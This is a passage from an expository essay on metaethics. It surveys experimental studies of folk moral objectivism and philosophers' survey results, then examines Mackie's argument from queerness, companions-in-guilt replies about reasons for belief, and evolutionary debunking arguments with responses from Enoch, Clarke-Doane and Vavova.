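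Asking people directly about objectivity does not seem to help. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective. One researcher judged that three people gave the intended meaning, that moral truth does not depend on minds, and the other judged that none did. About 40% gave an answer closer to the opposite, such as that everyone has a different view of what is moral.

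These results count against every confident reading of the early experiments, including Pölzler's. They count less against Pölzler and Wright, who explained their questions at length. But Bush and Moss point out that people who have just been taught some philosophy may no longer be reporting what they ordinarily think. Pölzler and Wright reply that people may have no definite view until someone explains the issue to them. If so, neither realists nor their opponents can use what people thought beforehand to put the burden of proof on the other side.

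### What objectivist talk signals

People may also have social reasons for saying that morality is objective or relative. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, suggest that people use such remarks to show whether they will put up with disagreement. Each of 210 Americans read a survey answer in which a man called John said either that a moral question can have at most one correct answer or that each side can be correct by its own standards. Participants thought the relativist John was more tolerant and empathic, had a better character and would make a better friend or colleague. In a second study, participants considered objectivists more serious about morality.

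These judgements also depended on whether the speaker shared the participant's moral opinion. Calling a moral view objective may make an ally seem steadfast but an opponent seem threatening. When the researchers asked participants to answer in a way that would impress someone, the participants' answers depended on whether that person agreed with them.

This might explain why the same person calls some moral claims objective and others relative. But participants' answers did not change when Moss and colleagues merely told them that someone who agreed or disagreed would evaluate them. People do judge others by such remarks, but it is much less clear that wanting to make a good impression affects their survey answers.

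### What philosophers think

Philosophers are less likely than other people to misunderstand the question, and most of them favour realism. Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest of its kind. Of those who answered the metaethics question, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% anti-realism. Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* reports that 59% of the atheists were realists, so belief in God cannot explain most of the support. An earlier survey in 2009, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, found that 56% of 931 philosophers favoured realism, but the 2020 survey drew on a wider population.

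Carini's title claims more than the figures support. The question asked respondents to choose between "moral realism" and "moral anti-realism", without separating minimal from robust realism. Some constructivists may therefore have called themselves realists, and the share who believe in stance-independent moral facts could be well below 62%. On the meaning of life, where the options were more explicit, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 33% for "subjective", 32% for "objective" and 16% for "nonexistent".

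The majority for realism among philosophers may be some evidence that the arguments for it are good, since philosophers have had time to weigh them, but it is not evidence that morality seems objective to everyone else. It may not even show how morality seems to philosophers in ordinary life, which could be why the 99 philosophers Pölzler and colleagues questioned gave less realist answers.

### Opinions and commitments

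Brink anticipated experiments of this kind in 1989. He was interested in what moral thought and practice presuppose, and said he was not predicting the results of an opinion poll. He was willing to admit that common opinion might be divided about realism or even hostile to it. For example, a man may tell a researcher that morality is a matter of opinion, then argue with his brother about the death penalty as if one of them had to be wrong. If his arguments make sense only on the assumption that there is a fact to be right about, he is committed to realism whatever he told the researcher.

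Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, accepts that surveys mostly capture first reactions, not considered commitments. But nobody has shown that the two differ in the way realists need. For example, a man might keep arguing with his brother because he wants to change his brother's mind, or because he thinks they share standards that settle the matter. Hopster therefore thinks the experiments challenge the presumption in favour of realism, even though they don't directly test it.

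The evidence is weaker for people outside the groups that researchers have studied. Most participants were American, many were students, and the few comparisons across countries used the same questions about disagreement that people seem to misread. The experiments also cannot show that realism is false, because stance-independent facts would not depend on majority opinion. Enoch's argument from deliberation, for example, does not use majority opinion as a premise.

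Pölzler and Wright suggest that moral sentences may differ in whether they purport to state objective facts. "Murder is wrong" might purport to state one, while "smoking in public places is wrong" might state a fact that depends on the speaker's standards, or no fact at all. Mackie's charge of error would then apply to the sentence about murder but not to the one about smoking, and a realist who showed that murder is objectively wrong would not have shown the same about smoking in public places.

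## The argument that objective values would be too strange to exist

Even if "murder is wrong" purports to state a stance-independent fact, there may be no such fact. Mackie's best-known reason for thinking so is the argument from queerness, by which he meant strangeness. Objective values, he wrote, would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". The argument has a metaphysical half, about what such values would be, and an epistemological half, about how anyone could know of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Joyce points out that the epistemological half depends on the metaphysical half, because people would need a strange way of knowing about values only if the values were themselves strange.

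### The argument in steps

Philosophers usually present the metaphysical half like this:

1. A claim such as "slavery is wrong" ascribes objective prescriptivity, a built-in demand on how to act, to something.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So no such claim is true.

Harvard University's *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a set of lecture notes, compares Mackie's argument with the case against phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in. If phlogiston existed, all flammable bodies would store it and release it when they burned. Nothing behaves like that, so there is no phlogiston. In both arguments, the first premise is about what a word means and the second is about what the world contains.

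Critics of naturalism think that calling a natural property "wrongness" no more shows that wrongness exists than calling oxygen "phlogiston" would show that phlogiston exists. Naturalists reply that moral words never committed anyone to objective prescriptivity, so they reject the first premise. Non-naturalists usually accept that premise and reject the second.

### Whether Mackie accepted the conclusion

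Mackie accepted the second premise, but he spent much of the same book defending moral views of his own. Gilbert Harman joked that it was almost as if Mackie had shown that God does not exist and then considered whether He is wise and loving.

Berker argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that Mackie's position was consistent. By his count, Mackie says 46 times that there are no objective values, but never that there are no moral values. When Mackie writes that "these claims are all false", Berker takes him to mean the claims to objectivity that accompany moral judgements, not the judgements themselves. Mackie compared value to colour. People may ordinarily assume that blue is in a pen exactly as it looks to them, and they may be wrong, but the pen is still blue. Similarly, slavery could be wrong even though its wrongness depends on human concerns. Mackie called his view subjectivism,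 and in a later book he described it as a reply to nihilism about value.

Moberger (2017), in *Not Just Errors*, agrees that Mackie was no nihilist but thinks he considered most moral judgements false. Mackie usually says that "most people" claim objectivity when they make moral judgements, which leaves room for exceptions. According to Moberger, the exceptions are judgements that report what the institution of morality requires, as a chess player might report that rooks do not move diagonally. These judgements also express support for the requirement. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, defends this reading with the example of luck. Some gamblers think luck is a quality that makes a person likely to win next time, and nobody has that quality. Other people call someone lucky only for having done better than anyone could have predicted, and they are often right. Ridge thinks Mackie wanted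 people to drop the mistaken uses of moral words and keep the harmless ones.

Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, stays closer to the traditional reading. He thinks Mackie did consider all claims like "giving to the poor is obligatory" untrue, and then proposed replacing the concepts in them with new ones that don't presuppose objectivity. People would have a practical motive for the change, since they want to cooperate but their sympathies are too limited to ensure that they do.

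Berker's reading seems to fit Mackie's wording best, though Berker admits it leaves some things unexplained, such as why Mackie also called himself a moral sceptic. A simple objection to Mackie is that we can be more certain that setting a cat on fire for fun is wrong than that any philosophical argument to the contrary is sound. Mackie can answer this more easily on some readings than on others. If Berker or Moberger is right, he can agree that setting the cat on fire is wrong. None of the readings helps robust realists, because on all of them Mackie denies that the wrongness is part of the fabric of the world.

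### Values that would move anyone who knew them

Mackie gave two illustrations of what an objective value would be like. One was Plato's Form of the Good, which motivates anyone who knows it. The other came from Samuel Clarke, an early eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that some actions are fitting in some situations, so that the situation itself requires the action. Joyce notes that these are different ideas. A situation could require an action even if nobody who understood this was motivated to act.

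Plato's idea that knowing the good is enough to move a person to act leads to an argument against objective values. Such values would not depend on anyone's attitudes, yet knowing about them would be enough to motivate a person. The argument is that nothing independent of people's attitudes could guarantee this, so there are no objective values.

The obvious reply is that people can recognise a duty and be unmoved. Hume's sensible knave admits that he is unjust and doesn't care. One could object that he is insincere, and that by "unjust" he means only what other people call unjust. But this is harder to believe of someone like Kant's correspondent Maria von Herbert, who wanted nothing at all. A person in her condition might still know that she ought to answer a friend's letter. If so, moral knowledge does not guarantee motivation, and realists don't have to believe in anything that, like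 Plato's Form of the Good, motivates everyone who knows it.

Some realists say instead that moral knowledge moves people to the extent that they are rational. This view allows for Maria, but it raises the question of why ignoring a moral fact would be irrational, which is no longer a question about motivation.

Lillehammer, in *The Argument from Queerness*, describes another reply. Suppose a woman rightly believes that she should return a wallet she has found, and sets off to do it. If everything seemed the same to her but she were mistaken, perhaps because the wallet was actually her own, she would still set off. Her belief moves her in both cases, and there is nothing strange about a state of mind that moves people.

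But many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. If they are right, a moral judgement that motivates people by itself must be a kind of desire, as non-cognitivists say. A realist who uses this reply therefore has to reject Hume's theory of motivation or say that the woman also wants to do what is right.

Mackie found it strange that awareness of an objective value could both inform and motivate a person. A realist can also reply that, if pain really is bad, awareness of its badness does this every day. Someone who touches a hot stove learns from the pain that something is wrong with her hand, and the same pain makes her pull it away.

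This is a good reply for hedonists, who think that value is found in experience. It is less useful to other realists, because pain motivates the person who feels it but need not deter others who know about it. Caligula knows that his victims are in pain, and this knowledge encourages him. Even the sufferer can lack the motivation to end the pain, since neurologists have described patients with brain damage who say that they feel pain but do not mind it. And if dislike is part of pain, the motivation may come from that attitude. Pain therefore makes it easier to believe in a mental state whose badness motivates the person who has it, but not in a duty that would motivate anyone who learned of it.

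### Reasons that hold whatever a person wants

Jonas Olson, a contemporary error theorist, agrees that the argument about motivation fails. Morton and Sampson (2014) report in *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness* that he rejects it because few non-naturalists believe moral judgement and motivation are so closely linked. He prefers an argument about categorical reasons, which is closer to Clarke's idea than to Plato's.

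Many reasons are not categorical. A chess player has a reason not to move her rook diagonally, but only because of the rules of chess. She would lose this reason if she gave up the game or the rules changed. Olson calls such reasons reducible, because they consist in facts about rules or about what would satisfy someone's desires. Moral reasons seem different. If the pain of farm animals is a moral reason not to eat meat, a person would still have that reason after losing interest in animals or moving to a country where everyone eats meat.

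The animals' pain is an ordinary fact, but Olson finds it strange that there could be a further fact that their pain *counts in favour* of not eating meat, whatever anybody wants and whatever rules they follow. He thinks every moral fact involves a relation of this kind, so if there are no such relations, there are no moral facts.

Mackie thought it natural to say that a stranger's agony gives a passer-by a reason to help, even if she has no desire to, but he thought that an institution makes such talk legitimate. Institutions in his sense include promising and chess. Human thought and behaviour create an institution's requirements, and nobody is logically committed to accepting them. Mackie denied that there are requirements "which simply are there, in the nature of things". If he was right, people who take part in the relevant institution can truly say that Caligula has a reason to stop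 torturing his victims, but Caligula does not overlook any feature of the world if he declines to take part.

The complaint about categorical reasons is largely that nothing explains them. We can explain a student's reason to read a logic book by her wish to pass an exam and the fact that reading it would help. Without anyone's wishes or rules, it is hard to see what could make a fact a reason to act. Richard Garner observed in 1990 that it is hard to make sense of a demand without a demander. Mackie thought that belief in a god could remove some of the mystery, since the demand would then come from a mind with purposes, but he was an atheist.

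Some realists try to explain the connection. Bengson and colleagues, for example, say that torture is by its nature an unbefitting way to treat something of moral worth. A sceptic will find unbefittingness as strange as the reason it is meant to explain. Other realists say that the connection between a person's agony and the reason to relieve it is as basic as anything could be. They can add that the student's case is not fully explained either, because one can still ask why wanting to pass an exam gives the student a reason to do what helps.

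### What strangeness proves

Lillehammer points out that strangeness could count against objective values in two ways. The idea of such values might be incoherent, like the idea of a round square. Or it might be coherent but extravagant, in which case people should not believe in objective values because the best account of the world does without them.

Proving that objective values are incoherent would refute realism, but it requires finding a contradiction. The argument about motivation comes closest, since it says that nothing can be both independent of attitudes and guaranteed to move people. Realists avoid the contradiction by giving up the claim that values are guaranteed to move people. Nobody seems to have found a contradiction in the idea that Caligula has a reason to stop, regardless of what he wants. Harvard University's notes also classify Mackie's argument as one that depends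 on experience, which a proof of incoherence would not.

Anyone who rejects objective values for the sake of economy has to explain why strange things in physics are acceptable. Mark Platts objected in 1980 that neutrinos are strange too, as are aardvarks and impressionist paintings. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay. The particle would have no charge and little or no mass, and it would pass through almost anything. If strangeness alone were a good reason for disbelief, physicists should have stopped looking for it long before they detected one in 1956.

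Olson answers that neutrinos stop seeming strange once people see how they fit into the natural order and help to explain observations. This is a fair answer, but it changes the complaint from objective values being unlike other things to their explaining nothing. Morton and Sampson argue that being unlike everything else could not be the problem anyway. In a world with no physical things, the first one to appear would be fundamentally different from everything else there, and this would be no reason to deny that it existed.

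According to a review of *Moral Error Theory*, Olson accepts that the charge of strangeness alone ends in stalemate, because some people see nothing strange about moral properties. He tries to break the stalemate with an evolutionary explanation of moral belief. Natural selection favoured people who kept agreements, returned favours and punished those who didn't. Belief in categorical reasons helped to make people behave this way, since nobody could evade a moral rule by claiming not to care about it. Olson then applies Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are preferable. If this account explains why people believe in categorical reasons, there is no need to suppose that any exist.

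Morton and Sampson ask why the simpler theory should be more likely to be true. A theory that describes natural selection and is silent about values is at least as probable as one that adds values to the same story, because it claims less. But error theorists are not silent. They say that there are no moral facts, and this is an additional claim. To support it, they need some evidence E for which

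P(E | there are no moral facts) > P(E | there are moral facts).

Morton and Sampson see no reason to think that natural selection would be more likely to give people a belief in categorical reasons in a world without moral facts, because moral facts would make no difference to how natural selection works. The belief seems equally likely to evolve whether or not there are moral facts, so its evolutionary origin doesn't favour either side.

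An anonymous referee objected that the same reasoning would protect Sneaky Witches from disbelief. These witches have magical powers but never use them when there is any chance of leaving evidence. No observation could count against them, yet surely people should believe that there are none. Morton and Sampson reply that they doubt people should believe this. Most people will find that hard to accept, since the lack of any evidence for such creatures seems reason enough to disbelieve in them.

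Even if Morton and Sampson are right, a person with no evidence either way should presumably suspend judgement about moral facts, and so would not be a realist. Realists therefore still need a positive reason to believe in moral facts, which Enoch's argument from deliberation is meant to supply. Its success would show that objective values are not superfluous, but if it fails, the argument for leaving them out on grounds of economy has some force. The strangeness of the values has little to do with either outcome.

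### Reasons for belief

Another reply is that the argument would abolish much more than morality. Philosophers call replies of this kind "companions in guilt" arguments, because they defend morality by showing that something respectable has the same feature. Terence Cuneo developed the best-known version in *The Normative Web* (2007), using reasons for belief. It goes roughly like this:

1. Moral reasons are supposed to be too strange to exist because they are categorical.
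2. Reasons for belief are categorical too. If a suspect's fingerprints are on the knife, a detective has a reason to believe that he held it, even if he is her brother and she would much rather not believe it.
3. So if categorical reasons are too strange to exist, there are no reasons to believe anything.
4. In that case, there is no reason to believe that moral reasons are too strange to exist.
5. But there are reasons to believe things, so categorical reasons are not too strange to exist.

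The fourth step does not show that error theory is false, since a theory could be true even if nobody had a reason to believe it. In *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, Zhou and Borchert call such a theory "toothless", a word they borrow from Cuneo. The case against error theory rests on the fifth step. They examine three ways an error theorist could respond.

Olson responds by denying that there are any categorical reasons for belief. He thinks the detective's reason is like the chess player's. People who take part in reasoning have to follow its rules, just as people who play chess have to follow the rules of chess, but there is no categorical reason to take part in either. Similarly, he says that Occam's razor is useful to people who want true beliefs because simpler theories tend to be true.

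Zhou and Borchert doubt that reasons can be reduced to desires or rules in this way. Suppose that the student who wants to pass her logic exam watches television instead of reading. If her reason to read consists only in her desire and the fact that reading would help, then she either didn't want to pass, wanted to watch television more, or didn't realise that reading would help. None of these is a failure of rationality, so nobody could ever be irrational about how to get what they want. They conclude that even her reason to read involves a relation of counting in favour that doesn't depend on her desires. An error theorist could accept that nobody is ever irrational in this sense, but that would be a surprising conclusion for an argument about morality.

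They also deny that a reason to believe something is just a reliable connection with the truth. Imagine some friends at a party who ask a Ouija board ordinary questions and get many wrong answers. They then ask it for the winning lottery numbers. Even if the board has a magical connection with the lottery, a person who buys a ticket with those numbers and believes it will win is irrational. Some philosophers would disagree, but they usually think that reliability helps to *explain* why there is a reason to believe something, not that the reason is only reliability.

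Olson later suggested that reasons for belief come from the function of belief, which is to help people find their way around the world by giving them mostly correct information. This is more promising, but naturalists can say the same about morality. David Copp, for example, thinks that morality has the function of helping people live together. If having a function is enough to make reasons for belief real, it is unclear why it should not be enough for moral reasons. Olson's account would then support naturalism rather than error theory. Murphy (2020) also argues that treating the two kinds of reason differently fails as a response to the companions-in-guilt argument.

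Christopher Cowie accepts that moral reasons and reasons for belief are both categorical, but he thinks we have a special justification for accepting reasons for belief, because denying that they exist is self-defeating in a way that denying moral reasons is not. He compares reasons for belief to numbers, which some philosophers who dislike abstract objects accept because science cannot do without them. These philosophers don't feel obliged to accept every other abstract object.

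Zhou and Borchert reply with the example of Alice, who disbelieves in ghosts and ghouls because they are spooky and spooky things don't exist. If scientists discovered ghosts, Alice could no longer reject ghouls merely for being spooky, though she could still reject them on the grounds that science doesn't need them. But the corresponding principle for Cowie would be that people should disbelieve in anything whose denial isn't self-defeating, and this would rule out almost everything, including tables.

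Cowie's defenders can answer that strangeness is only evidence against a thing's existence, and that a strong enough consideration can outweigh it in one case but not in another. Zhou and Borchert say that metaphysical principles do not work like this, because they concern what can exist at all. That is true of the charge of incoherence but not of the argument from economy, which does not require categorical reasons to be impossible. Still, the argument from economy gives Cowie less support than he needs. Once he has accepted categorical reasons for belief, moral reasons would only add more of a kind he already accepts, which is much less extravagant than adding a wholly new kind.

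Bart Streumer accepts all of the reply except its last step. He thinks there are no reasons of any kind, including reasons for belief. His view is consistent, but it implies that a person looking at her own hands has no reason to believe she has hands. Zhou and Borchert think it is more reasonable to suppose that his argument contains a mistake, even if nobody can find it. Similarly, people who first hear Zeno's arguments that nothing can move are right to go on believing in motion.

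Streumer answers that nobody can believe his theory. Anyone who understands it knows it implies that there is no reason to believe it, and he thinks people cannot believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. If he is right, his theory would seem incredible even if it were true, so its seeming incredible is not evidence against it.

This depends on what belief is. Zhou and Borchert imagine a student whose professor uses a classic sceptical argument to convince him that he has no reason for any of his beliefs. The student would surely still believe many things, such as that he is in a classroom. Streumer says that he is partly stipulating what "belief" means. But then he has shown only that people cannot believe his theory in a special sense of the word, while those who find it incredible are using the word in its ordinary sense.

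All three responses have drawbacks, so the companions-in-guilt argument makes it hard to maintain that categorical reasons as such are too strange to exist. But it doesn't show that any categorical reasons are moral. Lillehammer notes that the categorical demands might be purely formal, such as a demand that people's beliefs and desires be consistent. Caligula could meet every demand of that kind and still torture people.

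### How exposed each kind of built-in value is

Mackie did not object to natural properties, so his charge of strangeness poses little threat to naturalists. Boyd's cluster of human goods, for example, is no stranger than health. The first premise of Mackie's argument, that moral words ascribe objective prescriptivity, is a more serious problem for naturalists. If it is true, the property they identify as wrongness is real but isn't wrongness. Surveys of what ordinary people believe do not settle whether the premise is true.

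Townend (2020), in *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, suggests that realists could avoid the argument by accepting facts about goodness and badness but not facts about reasons or obligations. This escapes Olson's version, since nothing would count in favour of anything. But slavery could then be bad without anyone having a moral reason, let alone a duty, to end it, and most realists want to claim much more than that.

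Non-naturalists who believe in categorical reasons are the argument's proper target, and they most need the companions-in-guilt reply. Relaxed realists such as Scanlon seem better protected, because they say that truths about reasons add nothing to the world, so Occam's razor has nothing to remove. But if the strangeness lies in a fact's authority over Caligula regardless of what he wants, denying that this authority is something extra in the world does not make it less strange.

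A moral law that only linked kinds of acts to wrongness would be about as strange as a law of nature that does more than summarise events. It would be stranger if it also had authority over people who reject it, as Väyrynen thinks a moral law should. Those who say that wrongness is part of what torture is need no separate law to connect the two. But in their view, the nature of an act that anyone could describe in ordinary words includes a demand, which is close to what Mackie found incredible in Clarke.

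Leslie's theory that value created the universe is the most vulnerable to this argument, because it holds that ethical requirements have creative power as well as authority. Since Mackie found no contradiction in the theory, his objection can only be that it is extravagant. The comparison with reasons for belief does not help Leslie, because a reason to believe something does not produce the belief by itself.

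## How anyone could know about mind-independent values

In the epistemological half of his argument from queerness, Mackie asks how anyone could know about objective values, even if they exist. A bystander can see that Caligula's victim is bleeding and hear that he is in pain, but she doesn't see or hear that his pain gives Caligula a reason to stop, whatever Caligula wants. Mackie thought that to know this, she would need a special faculty of moral perception or intuition, quite unlike her other ways of knowing things.

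Mackie also saw that a realist could best reply with a point made by the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price, that the senses don't seem to account for knowledge of number, identity or necessity either. Mackie believed empiricists could explain most of these cases. Knowledge of numbers has turned out to be at least as puzzling as he feared, and the modern form of his challenge comes from the philosophy of mathematics.

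### The Benacerraf-Field challenge

In 1973, Paul Benacerraf argued that if numbers exist independently of people, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. He favoured a causal theory of knowledge, which says that a person can know about something only if she has some causal connection to it, and numbers don't cause anything. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, notes that almost all philosophers have rejected this theory, which also leaves it unclear how people know general truths. Even Alvin Goldman, who devised the theory, had not meant it to cover mathematics.

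Hartry Field restated the problem in 1989 without relying on a theory of knowledge. He grants that people's mathematical beliefs are true and have some justification, then asks why they fit the facts so well. He thinks that if this seems impossible in principle to explain, people have a reason to give up the beliefs, whatever else supports them.

Beliefs that come from perception pass this test. Natural selection favoured creatures that could tell where the cliffs and predators were, and neuroscientists can partly explain how light from a cliff leads to a belief about a cliff. Field asks only whether people who trust a group of beliefs can explain why those beliefs are reliable, so these explanations don't have to convince a sceptic who suspects that everyone is a brain in a vat. Such a sceptic would reject them because scientists relied on perception to find them.

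Clarke-Doane points out that the challenge arises for any truths that are independent of people and cause nothing, so it doesn't depend on numbers being peculiar objects. Most non-naturalists think basic moral truths are like this. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that the strongest challenge to realists like himself is to explain the correlation between normative beliefs and normative truths. Two things are often correlated because one produces the other. But robust realists deny that people's disapproval makes slavery wrong, and if its wrongness has no effects, the wrongness didn't produce their disapproval.

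Naturalists can explain moral knowledge more easily. If wrongness consists in something like thwarting human needs, then an act's wrongness can cause people to notice it. Faraci thinks this ordinary causal explanation is more plausible than Enoch's. But it requires moral facts to explain events, and Harman denied that they do.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that the origin of people's values makes the match between belief and truth even harder to explain. She begins with judgements that people make in almost every culture, such as that they should care for their own children and return favours. Natural selection would have favoured creatures who made these judgements. Creatures who thought they had a reason to attack their own young would soon have died out.

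Street thinks that our ancestors inherited simple tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks, rather than ready-made moral opinions. She thinks people later put these tendencies into words, reflected on them and sometimes rejected them. But if humans had evolved like lions, males would often have felt that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and human moral opinions would have been different too. Darwin imagined that if people had evolved like hive-bees, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

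Street admits that this account of evolution is speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the hypotheses that she and Richard Joyce rely on. These doubts don't by themselves remove the problem for realists, because it would also arise if upbringing or culture shaped people's values without regard to moral truth.

According to Street, realists must say either that natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth or that it led people towards moral truth. In the first case, she says, people are like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. They might arrive, but only by chance. Similarly, if parents really should care for their children, it would be a coincidence that natural selection made them think so.

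One could object that reasoning can correct natural selection's influence on our values. People have thought about morality for thousands of years and corrected many mistakes. Street replies that they can test a value only against their other values. If natural selection distorted all the values they started with, they have been judging distorted values by other distorted values.

Realists who say that natural selection led people towards moral truth are making a scientific claim. Derek Parfit suggested that just as natural selection gave cheetahs speed, it may have given humans the ability to respond to reasons. There are then two competing explanations of why parents think they should care for their children:

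- Tracking: parents should care for their children, and ancestors who grasped this truth left more descendants.
- Adaptive link: ancestors who felt that they should care for their children did so, and more of their children survived.

Street thinks the adaptive-link account is better than the tracking account in three ways. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention moral truth. It is clearer, because it is hard to see how failing to notice a non-natural fact could kill a creature, as failing to notice a fire or a predator can. It also explains more, such as why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, a tendency that many now reject on reflection. Favouring one's own group often meant helping relatives or people likely to return the favour. Defenders of the tracking account can't explain the tendency by claiming that outsiders really matter less.

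Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to the tracking account fail. The account is most promising for naturalists. If what makes it right to care for a child is that the child needs food and protection, then parents who notice these needs have noticed something that affects survival. Street thinks that natural selection can explain why parents notice hunger, but that naturalists must still explain how people came to be right that goodness consists in meeting such needs rather than in, say, defeating rivals.

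Non-naturalists seem to do worse here. The truth of the parents' moral belief adds nothing to the explanation that parents fed their children and the children lived. People who think value depends on attitudes avoid the dilemma, because whatever shaped people's attitudes would also have shaped the truth about value.

### The reply that survival is good

Enoch accepts that natural selection didn't favour moral beliefs for being true, but he denies that this makes a match between belief and truth a coincidence. Two things can also be correlated because a third explains both. Natural selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive, including the belief that survival is good and that parents should protect their children. If survival is good on the whole, such beliefs tend to be true. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, a phrase from Leibniz, who thought God had arranged for minds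 and bodies to correspond without affecting each other. Enoch's harmony doesn't involve God.

Erik Wielenberg gives a similar explanation for beliefs about rights. As Cuneo describes it, the mental abilities that enable a creature to believe it has moral rights also give it those rights, so any creature that believes it has them is correct.

These explanations rely on moral premises, and critics say this assumes what is in question. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) compares someone who replies this way to a man who has just learned from an optometrist that he may be colour-blind. He can't reassure himself by looking at a wall and announcing that it is green. Ronald Dworkin came close to this kind of reply when he suggested that people could count it as luck that their useful beliefs were also true.

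Björnsson and Francén Olinder think Enoch makes the challenge too easy to meet. There must be some explanation of why people hold their moral beliefs, and anyone who adds that the beliefs are true has then explained why they match the truth. Darwin's imaginary bee-people could likewise say that killing one's brothers really is a duty, that natural selection made them believe so, and that this explains why their belief matches the truth.

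Enoch could answer that the bee-people are wrong, and that nobody can defend a way of forming beliefs without using some of the beliefs it produces. Scientists, for example, have to trust their eyes when they explain why eyes are reliable. This is a fair point, but cliffs help explain why people believe in cliffs, whereas the goodness of survival doesn't help explain why people believe that survival is good. The explanation is only that the belief helped people to survive. Enoch concedes that it remains something of a miracle that natural selection favours what happens to be good.

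Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues by cases that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already have. If pain is bad, natural selection pushed people towards the truth when it made them avoid pain. If it isn't, people would be badly mistaken about value even if nobody had ever thought of evolution. This is correct, but it won't help someone who wants to know whether pain is bad.

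### Whether the match could be luck

The claim that moral beliefs are true only by luck might mean that they could easily have been false. Clarke-Doane calls a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been false. Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at the right moment has a true belief about the time, but not a safe one. Clarke-Doane calls a belief "sensitive" if the person would not have held it had it been false. A vain man's belief that he sings well may be true without being sensitive, because he would think so even if he sang badly.

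Clarke-Doane argues that the belief that parents should care for their children may pass both tests. People could have been wrong about this only if the moral truth had been different, or if they had believed something else while the truth stayed the same. Most philosophers think that basic moral truths are metaphysically necessary and so could not have been different. And if Street is right, natural selection made it almost inevitable that people would hold this belief. So a moral belief seems to be safer when evolution explains it better.

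He makes the same point with probabilities. Let p be a basic moral truth, and let B be the fact that people believe it. Then

P(p) = 1 and P(B) ≈ 1, so P(p and B) ≈ 1.

A match that was almost certain to occur isn't a coincidence in any ordinary sense.

Joyce's argument seems to show at least that moral beliefs are not sensitive, where a belief is sensitive if we would not hold it were it false. He compares a world with real moral requirements to one without any, and says that natural selection would produce the same moral judgements in both. But if basic moral truths are necessary, only one of these worlds is possible. On the standard theory of counterfactual conditionals, anything would have been the case if a necessary truth had been false. It is then trivially true that we would not have believed a basic moral truth had it been false, so our beliefs in such truths count as sensitive by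 default.

This looks like a technicality, since it seems sensible to ask what people would have believed if nothing had been morally wrong. Clarke-Doane replies that many ordinary beliefs would fail the same test. Most people think that atoms arranged in the shape of a car make up a car, but some metaphysicians deny that cars exist. If those metaphysicians had been right, everyone else would still have believed in cars, yet hardly anyone takes this as a reason to doubt that cars exist.

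Clarke-Doane concludes that the story of evolution doesn't undermine moral beliefs unless it gives reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. He calls the general principle Modal Security. It faces a difficult case. Suppose a machine that sorts sentences into logical truths and others has always been right. It then correctly labels five sentences in a row as logical truths, and a reliable source tells you that it was stuck. Those sentences could not have failed to be logical truths, and the stuck machine could not have labeled them differently, so each of your five new beliefs seems safe. But you should surely stop trusting the machine. Clarke-Doane answers that it could easily have received a sentence that wasn't a logical truth and given it the same label, so you could easily have formed a false belief of the same kind. This answer works only if there is a principled way to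 say which beliefs are of the same kind, and he admits that without one Modal Security may not be viable.

The defence also depends on moral truths being metaphysically necessary. If Rosen is right that moral laws could have been different, both worlds Joyce compares are possible, and moral beliefs are not sensitive. Non-naturalists who adopt Rosen's view to avoid unexplained necessary connections therefore lose part of Clarke-Doane's reply to Street. Clarke-Doane's argument for safety is also less convincing for beliefs about slavery or the treatment of animals, which vary widely between societies, than for beliefs about children.

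Even a safe and sensitive belief may seem unjustified if it has no connection with the facts, a worry that *Modal Security* (2020) considers. Björnsson and Francén Olinder raise this worry about Enoch's view. They say that if people would find a judgement plausible for exactly the same reasons whether or not it was true, its plausibility is no sign that it is true. Enoch replies that if a theory of knowledge implies that nobody can know racist discrimination is unjust, the theory is probably wrong. His critics agree that people know such discrimination is unjust, but would rather reject his claim that moral facts have no effects.

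Clarke-Doane doesn't claim that his argument proves moral beliefs true or justified. A theologian could argue in the same way that truths about God are necessary and that she could not easily have believed anything else. Like Field, Clarke-Doane grants from the start that the beliefs are true and asks whether learning where they came from should make anyone give them up.

### Doubting every moral belief at once

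Vavova thinks Street's argument fails for a different reason. A sceptic may point out that your senses could be deceiving you about the colour of a wall, but she has no particular evidence that they are. An optometrist who tells you that your colour vision is faulty has test results to support the claim. Vavova thinks Street's argument is interesting only if it resembles the optometrist's, so it needs evidence that people's moral beliefs are probably mistaken.

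In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova asks where this evidence could come from. The useful beliefs that natural selection favours must also differ from the true ones. People readily accept that they do because they can think of examples such as racism, which may once have been useful to those who practised it but is wrong. But the belief that racism is wrong is itself a moral belief. If Street asks people to set aside all their moral beliefs, they can no longer say that the useful ones and the true ones differ. For all they know, morality might be about having as many descendants as possible. If she lets them keep some moral beliefs, they can keep the belief that pain is bad, and a reply like Enoch's becomes available again.

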